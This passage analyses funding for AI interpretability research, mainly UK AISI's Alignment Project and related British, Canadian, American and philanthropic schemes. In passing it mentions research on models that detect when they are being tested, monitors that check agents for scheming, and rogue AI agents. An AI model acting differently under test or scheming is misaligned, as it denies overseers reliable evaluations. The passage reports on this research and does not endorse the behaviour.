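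AISI's announcement doesn't break down the projects or the money by area. It lists the winners' fields as mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science "and more", and gives three projects as examples. Some winners have described their own projects, including three research groups in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), two teams in Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and two economists in Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Including AISI's three examples, seven projects have a known subject.

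| Project | Subject | Interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| Test awareness (Tübingen) | How models detect tests, and how to counteract it | Partly, through probes and steering |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system designed to reason in language that people can inspect | Only in the broadest sense |
| Energy Conserving Descent (Stanford) | A training method with more predictable results | No |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Rules and incentives for AI systems | No |
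| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerous system | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | The data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | No |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions (Toulouse, Northwestern) | The economics of misalignment and trust | No |

The number of projects that count as interpretability depends on the definition. LawZero's system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This would probably count as interpretability under the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which included chains of thought in its section on the subject. Under the narrower definition, which requires studying the model's internal workings, only the Tübingen project clearly qualifies.

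One interpretability project in seven is very weak evidence about the other 53 projects. Even if the seven were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the number of interpretability projects would run from 1 to 33 out of 60. They aren't random, since AISI chose its three examples to show how varied the projects were. Given the range of grant sizes, the grant to Tübingen must be between 0.2% and 3.7% of the £27 million, so interpretability's share is at least 0.2%.

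### From AISI's questions to AISI's grants

The Tübingen project shows how an agenda can direct funding. UK AISI's published questions for applicants included whether researchers could detect and prevent a model's awareness that it is being tested. UK AISI cited a 2025 paper by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues as existing work on the problem. Abdelnabi and two other researchers won the grant.

The money will pay five people to work full time on a two-year project on the problem. They plan to publish benchmarks, probing methods, code for steering models and instructions for training model organisms. ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the work advances six of the fund's research areas, one of which is access to internal mechanisms, so even this grant isn't entirely for interpretability.

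The grant closely matches the question, but this shows only that the agency funded what it said it would fund. The agenda itself may have made little difference. Abdelnabi was already studying test awareness, and her team might have won the same money from a general call for alignment research. The agenda would have mattered more if it had drawn in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and the fund did try to attract mathematicians and economists.

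It is harder for the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus to influence research funding, because neither comes with money to award. Someone at another organisation has to read the text, change their mind because of it, and then persuade others to change the budget.

The Consensus cannot have prompted AISI's interest, because AISI said in March 2025, a month before the Singapore meeting, that it was keen to fund research on interpretability for worst-case guarantees. The first full edition of the Report had come out at the end of January, so it could in principle have played a part.

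The fund's own account of its purpose points to sources other than the assessments. In it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that today's methods are probably insufficient for future systems and that small experiments already show signs of AI acting against its objectives. It refers to "a growing global consensus" on the urgency of alignment but cites no document. Its interpretability questions cite technical papers, including the work on sparse autoencoders and lie detection, but not the Report or the Consensus. AISI employs people who can read those papers themselves, so it needed a synthesis less than a ministry without such staff would.

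The UK government gives more political reasons in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It connects alignment research with public trust in AI and with new jobs.

The Report may again have influenced funding through its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the expert advisers guiding the fund's direction. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it gives the advisers no role in choosing winners. If Bengio's standing as chair did help to shape the fund, the effect on interpretability is unclear. He founded the non-profit LawZero, whose Scientist AI project tries to build a system that is easier to inspect from the start, instead of decoding the systems that companies already sell.

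Maksym Andriushchenko also connects the Tübingen project to the Report. He leads one of the three groups and helped to write the 2026 edition, which reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. That edition came out about five months after first applications to the fund closed on 10 September 2025, so it can't have prompted the application, though the same evidence about test awareness may well have informed both.

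### AISI's smaller schemes and the 2026 Budget

AISI's two other schemes put little emphasis on interpretability. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how society can cope with AI failures. The themes AISI lists include secure infrastructure, personal privacy and how AI agents behave when they interact. The British government announced the scheme at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bengio's team wrote the interim Report for the same summit, so the planning of the grants and the Report must have overlapped.

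The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists cyber-attacks and misuse as examples of fundable subjects. It doesn't name interpretability, although applicants could propose other subjects. AISI also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A reader might apply the same counterfactual test to the assessments, but it is harder to apply there, because applicants can say what they would do without the money and nobody can ask what AISI would have funded without the Report.

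In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project and almost twice AISI's stated annual budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement alongside recent security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

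HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) similarly justified the package by the need to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the £120 million as funding for AISI's testing and research, so some may reach the Model Transparency team, which works on probes and other white-box methods. If it does, the hacking incidents are a much more likely cause than a cautious paragraph in the Report, because a hacked website is easier for a minister to explain to the public than the case for studying a model's activations.

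### Why "not ready" can raise or lower a budget

A verdict of immaturity doesn't tell a funder what to do. Suppose a funder wants a reliable test for deception by 2030 and has £10 million to spend. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a method succeeds without the money, $p_1$ the chance with it, and $V$ the value of success. The expected gain from the grant is

$$G = V(p_1 - p_0)$$

In an invented example, £10 million would raise interpretability's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and a more mature method's from 60% to 62%. The funder should then choose interpretability, which has more room for improvement because it is less developed. But if AI companies already spend heavily on interpretability, the same money might raise its chance only from 10% to 11%, and the mature method would be the better choice. An assessment that calls a field "immature" describes its chance of success without the money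 ($p_0$), but the funding decision depends on how much the money would raise that chance ($p_1 - p_0$).

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues came closer to what funders need because its tractability scores estimated what extra money would achieve. Its fairly high score for checking and applying interpretability methods supports funding that work, even if the methods are unreliable now.

Funding decisions also depend on when a government expects dangerous systems. Two governments could fully accept the Report's verdict, yet one that expects such systems in 2027 may prefer to spend on safeguards that already work, while one planning for 2035 can wait for a difficult field to develop.

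The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that dates from 2024 and is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and probabilistic programming. The January 2025 Report stated that no strong mathematical guarantees of safety existed for current models, so ARIA was evidently willing to fund research at least as far from readiness as interpretability. Its choice also shows how doubts about interpretability can help formal methods, because anyone who thinks that inspecting a network can never prove it safe has a reason to try them.

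By contrast, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. The team's experiments had given it information about the difference $p_1 - p_0$ in the equation, which a general assessment of the field could not provide.

This makes influence hard to detect from total spending. An admirer of the Report could credit it with a later rise in interpretability spending, because governments wanted to fix the field's weaknesses, or with a fall, because they wanted to stop wasting money. Since the Report could be credited with either change, neither would be evidence that it had influenced funding.

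The types of project funded would be more informative. A funder who followed the 2025 Singapore Consensus would pay for experiments that compare mechanistic methods with black-box baselines, and might be less keen on projects that only look for more features. The benchmarks and model organisms from Tübingen could be useful for such comparisons. Even so, this funding wouldn't clearly be due to the Consensus, because AISI had asked for such comparisons in its own agenda, published two days earlier.

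Wording can also create a false impression of support. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, published an AI strategy in February 2026 that aims to make the UK a leader in "explainable" systems by 2031. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* describes a new laboratory for fundamental AI research, with up to £40 million over six years, as an early part of that strategy. But a system can be explainable without a mechanistic account of its model, so counting the £40 million as interpretability funding would be a mistake.

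### Canada joins the British fund

Canada's contribution is small and goes to projects within the Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, pays for them through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. At the maximum rate, the four projects would use up the $1 million in about 18 months.

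Two of the projects belong to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of Amii, a research institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) describes the projects' aim as making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure, which could involve almost any method.

The Canadian institute had backed the British fund for alignment research since its launch, and Australia joined in February 2026. Because both supported an existing British fund, their backing is weak evidence that either government reached its own conclusion about what to support.

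### What the White House asked for

The United States made the most explicit request for investment in interpretability. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Science Foundation.

The plan says that specialists often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output, and the Report's summary box on technical challenges makes nearly the same point. This is some evidence that the Report influenced the plan, but many people had already made the point, including Dario Amodei in his essay three months before the plan.

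The plan also addressed a different problem, that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, national security and other settings where lives are at stake. The Report treats poor understanding of AI systems mainly as something that makes several risks worse. An official who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster could therefore support interpretability research without sharing the Report's main concerns.

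The American plan does not explain the British fund either. Transformer notes that the Alignment Project came a week after the White House called for similar funding. A week is too short to assemble a coalition of governments, companies and charities, so AISI must have planned the fund before it read the final plan. A concern already common among AI specialists in both countries better explains the two announcements.

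The plan was also only a request. An agency can respond by starting a new programme, by relabelling work it already pays for, or by doing nothing until Congress provides the money. Only the first clearly gives researchers more money. Tracing the Report's effect through the plan would require showing that the Report influenced the request and that the request produced new awards.

### Private money came first

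Philanthropists were funding interpretability well before any government had assessed it. In April 2022, two years before the interim Report, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects on deep learning. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists interpretability as one of the research directions, with recipients at universities including Northeastern, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto.

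One recipient, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, now shares the Alignment Project grant for a more predictable training method. An analyst who classified grants by researchers' reputations could easily count that grant as interpretability research.

Individual groups received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for research, mentoring and open course materials on mechanistic interpretability. The research organisation Timaeus received $1.56 million in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* says that the organisation studies how a model's training data and structure determine its behaviour in new situations, which is close to interpretability but not the same subject. The first full Report came out at the end of January 2025, so Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have approved such grants in response to it.

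Public funding has since become large compared with philanthropic funding. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times that, though its grants can cover more than one year and some of the money comes from companies and charities.

The AI industry also pays for outside research that uses other methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One went to Apollo Research for black-box monitors that check AI agents for signs of scheming. Apollo had compiled the main review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, so it almost certainly knew about the alternative when it chose a black-box project. It may have thought that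 such monitors would be useful sooner.

OpenAI explained its gift to the Alignment Project by saying that outsiders should explore ideas that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". That is a reasonable argument for supporting several immature fields at once, but it is no reason to favor interpretability over game theory or cryptography, which the fund also covers.

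The largest gap in these comparisons is the companies' own research, because lists of grants don't include the salaries and computing costs of interpretability teams like those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those two companies may well spend more on interpretability than all the public programmes combined. If so, an official assessment could affect total spending most by changing the minds of a few research directors. The best-documented change of mind, at Google DeepMind, came from the team's own experiments.
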